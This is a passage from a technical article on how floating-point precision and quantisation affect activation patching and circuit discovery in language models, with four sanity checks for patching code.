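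Small errors matter more when a model makes a discrete choice. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result much more than the original error would have. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute error in the logits. It recommends higher precision and unprocessed weights.

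Generating text involves a similar choice at every token. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared TinyLlama's outputs in BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format, when the model always chose the most likely token. The two agreed in only 41% of cases, although repeated runs in the same format were identical. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text. Patching experiments should therefore compare logits on a fixed prompt where possible, because a changed answer after many generated tokens may not be caused by the patch.

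### Do circuits survive quantisation?

Quantisation rounds much more coarsely than BF16, and there is little evidence on how it affects circuits. *PAHQ* (2025) found that simple 8-bit rounding made ACDC, the automated circuit search, ineffective because it rounded small activations to zero. If an 8-bit format covers −10 to 10 in equal steps, each step is about 0.08, so an activation of 0.03 becomes 0. PAHQ avoids this by using higher precision for the head under study and low precision elsewhere. On three tasks, it scored more than 40% higher than simple 8-bit rounding on a standard measure of how well the search identifies circuit edges.

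This shows that quantisation can make the search fail, but not that the circuit has disappeared. The model may still use the same heads while the rounding hides their individual effects.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) offers some evidence that heads keep their roles after quantisation. The researchers chose 30 heads that attended strongly to the answer in the full-precision model, then steered those heads in a version with 4-bit activations. On Qwen3-4B, the retrieval score rose from 0.420 to 0.541, and two other models also improved, so the heads still influenced retrieval. Steering helped the full-precision models about as much, so it didn't repair the damage from quantisation.

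Keeping the ten most important heads at 8 bits recovered 23–34% of the performance gap on the study's probe. Keeping random heads at 8 bits recovered none of the gap on the two Qwen models, but about half as much as the chosen heads on Llama-3.2-3B. None of these changes had a clear effect on three broader benchmarks. Path patching found a circuit for induction but not for retrieval, though it covered only the top 12 heads for each task and could have missed other heads.

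*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) tests whether 4-bit quantisation disrupts task circuits in nine models. It measures how far each head's activations drift, then checks whether raising the suspected layers to 8 bits restores performance. The check matters because an activation can change a lot without affecting the answer. The paper's subtitle, *Why the Next Bit Should Be Spent Globally*, suggests that protecting a few locations is not the best use of extra precision.

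A circuit found in a full-precision model is therefore a reasonable starting point for studying its quantised version, but the evidence is too limited to assume that the same heads matter equally in both.

### Four checks

The first three checks test the patching code, and the last compares the patched program with the deployed one.

1. Patch a head with its own output from the same prompt. The logits should match the run with the hook but no patch bit for bit, if both runs use the same batch and the saved value keeps its original precision. Next, compare the hooked program with the program before anyone added the hook. A small difference here means that the hook has changed the rounding, probably by preventing a fusion.
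2. Add up the heads' contributions and the output projection's bias. The total should equal the attention layer's output, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code may be using the wrong columns or omitting the bias.
3. Set all of a layer's head outputs to zero, and separately replace the layer's output with its bias. Both runs should give the same logits. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which have no bias here, the replacement is zero. Replacing every head with its mean should likewise match replacing the layer's output with its mean over the same tokens.
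4. Ablate the same heads in both programs, on the same prompts and with the same replacement values. The strongest heads should come out in nearly the same order, while heads with almost equal effects may swap places.

The first check also passes if the hook isn't attached, which can happen when someone misspells a hook name in TransformerLens. So it needs a second test with a patch that should change the output, such as zeroing a whole layer. Dumas' nnterp runs a test like this and also checks that attention weights sum to one, which would catch a hook on the scores before the softmax.

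For the last check, the researcher needs to know how much the ranking varies by chance. They can estimate this by ranking the heads separately on two halves of the prompts in the same program. The rankings from the two programs should agree about as well as the rankings from the two halves. If they agree much less, the programs probably differ in a way that matters for the circuit.

If the deployed engine accepts only weight edits, the researcher can compare the ten strongest heads with ten random ones, which takes at most 20 edited builds instead of one for every head.
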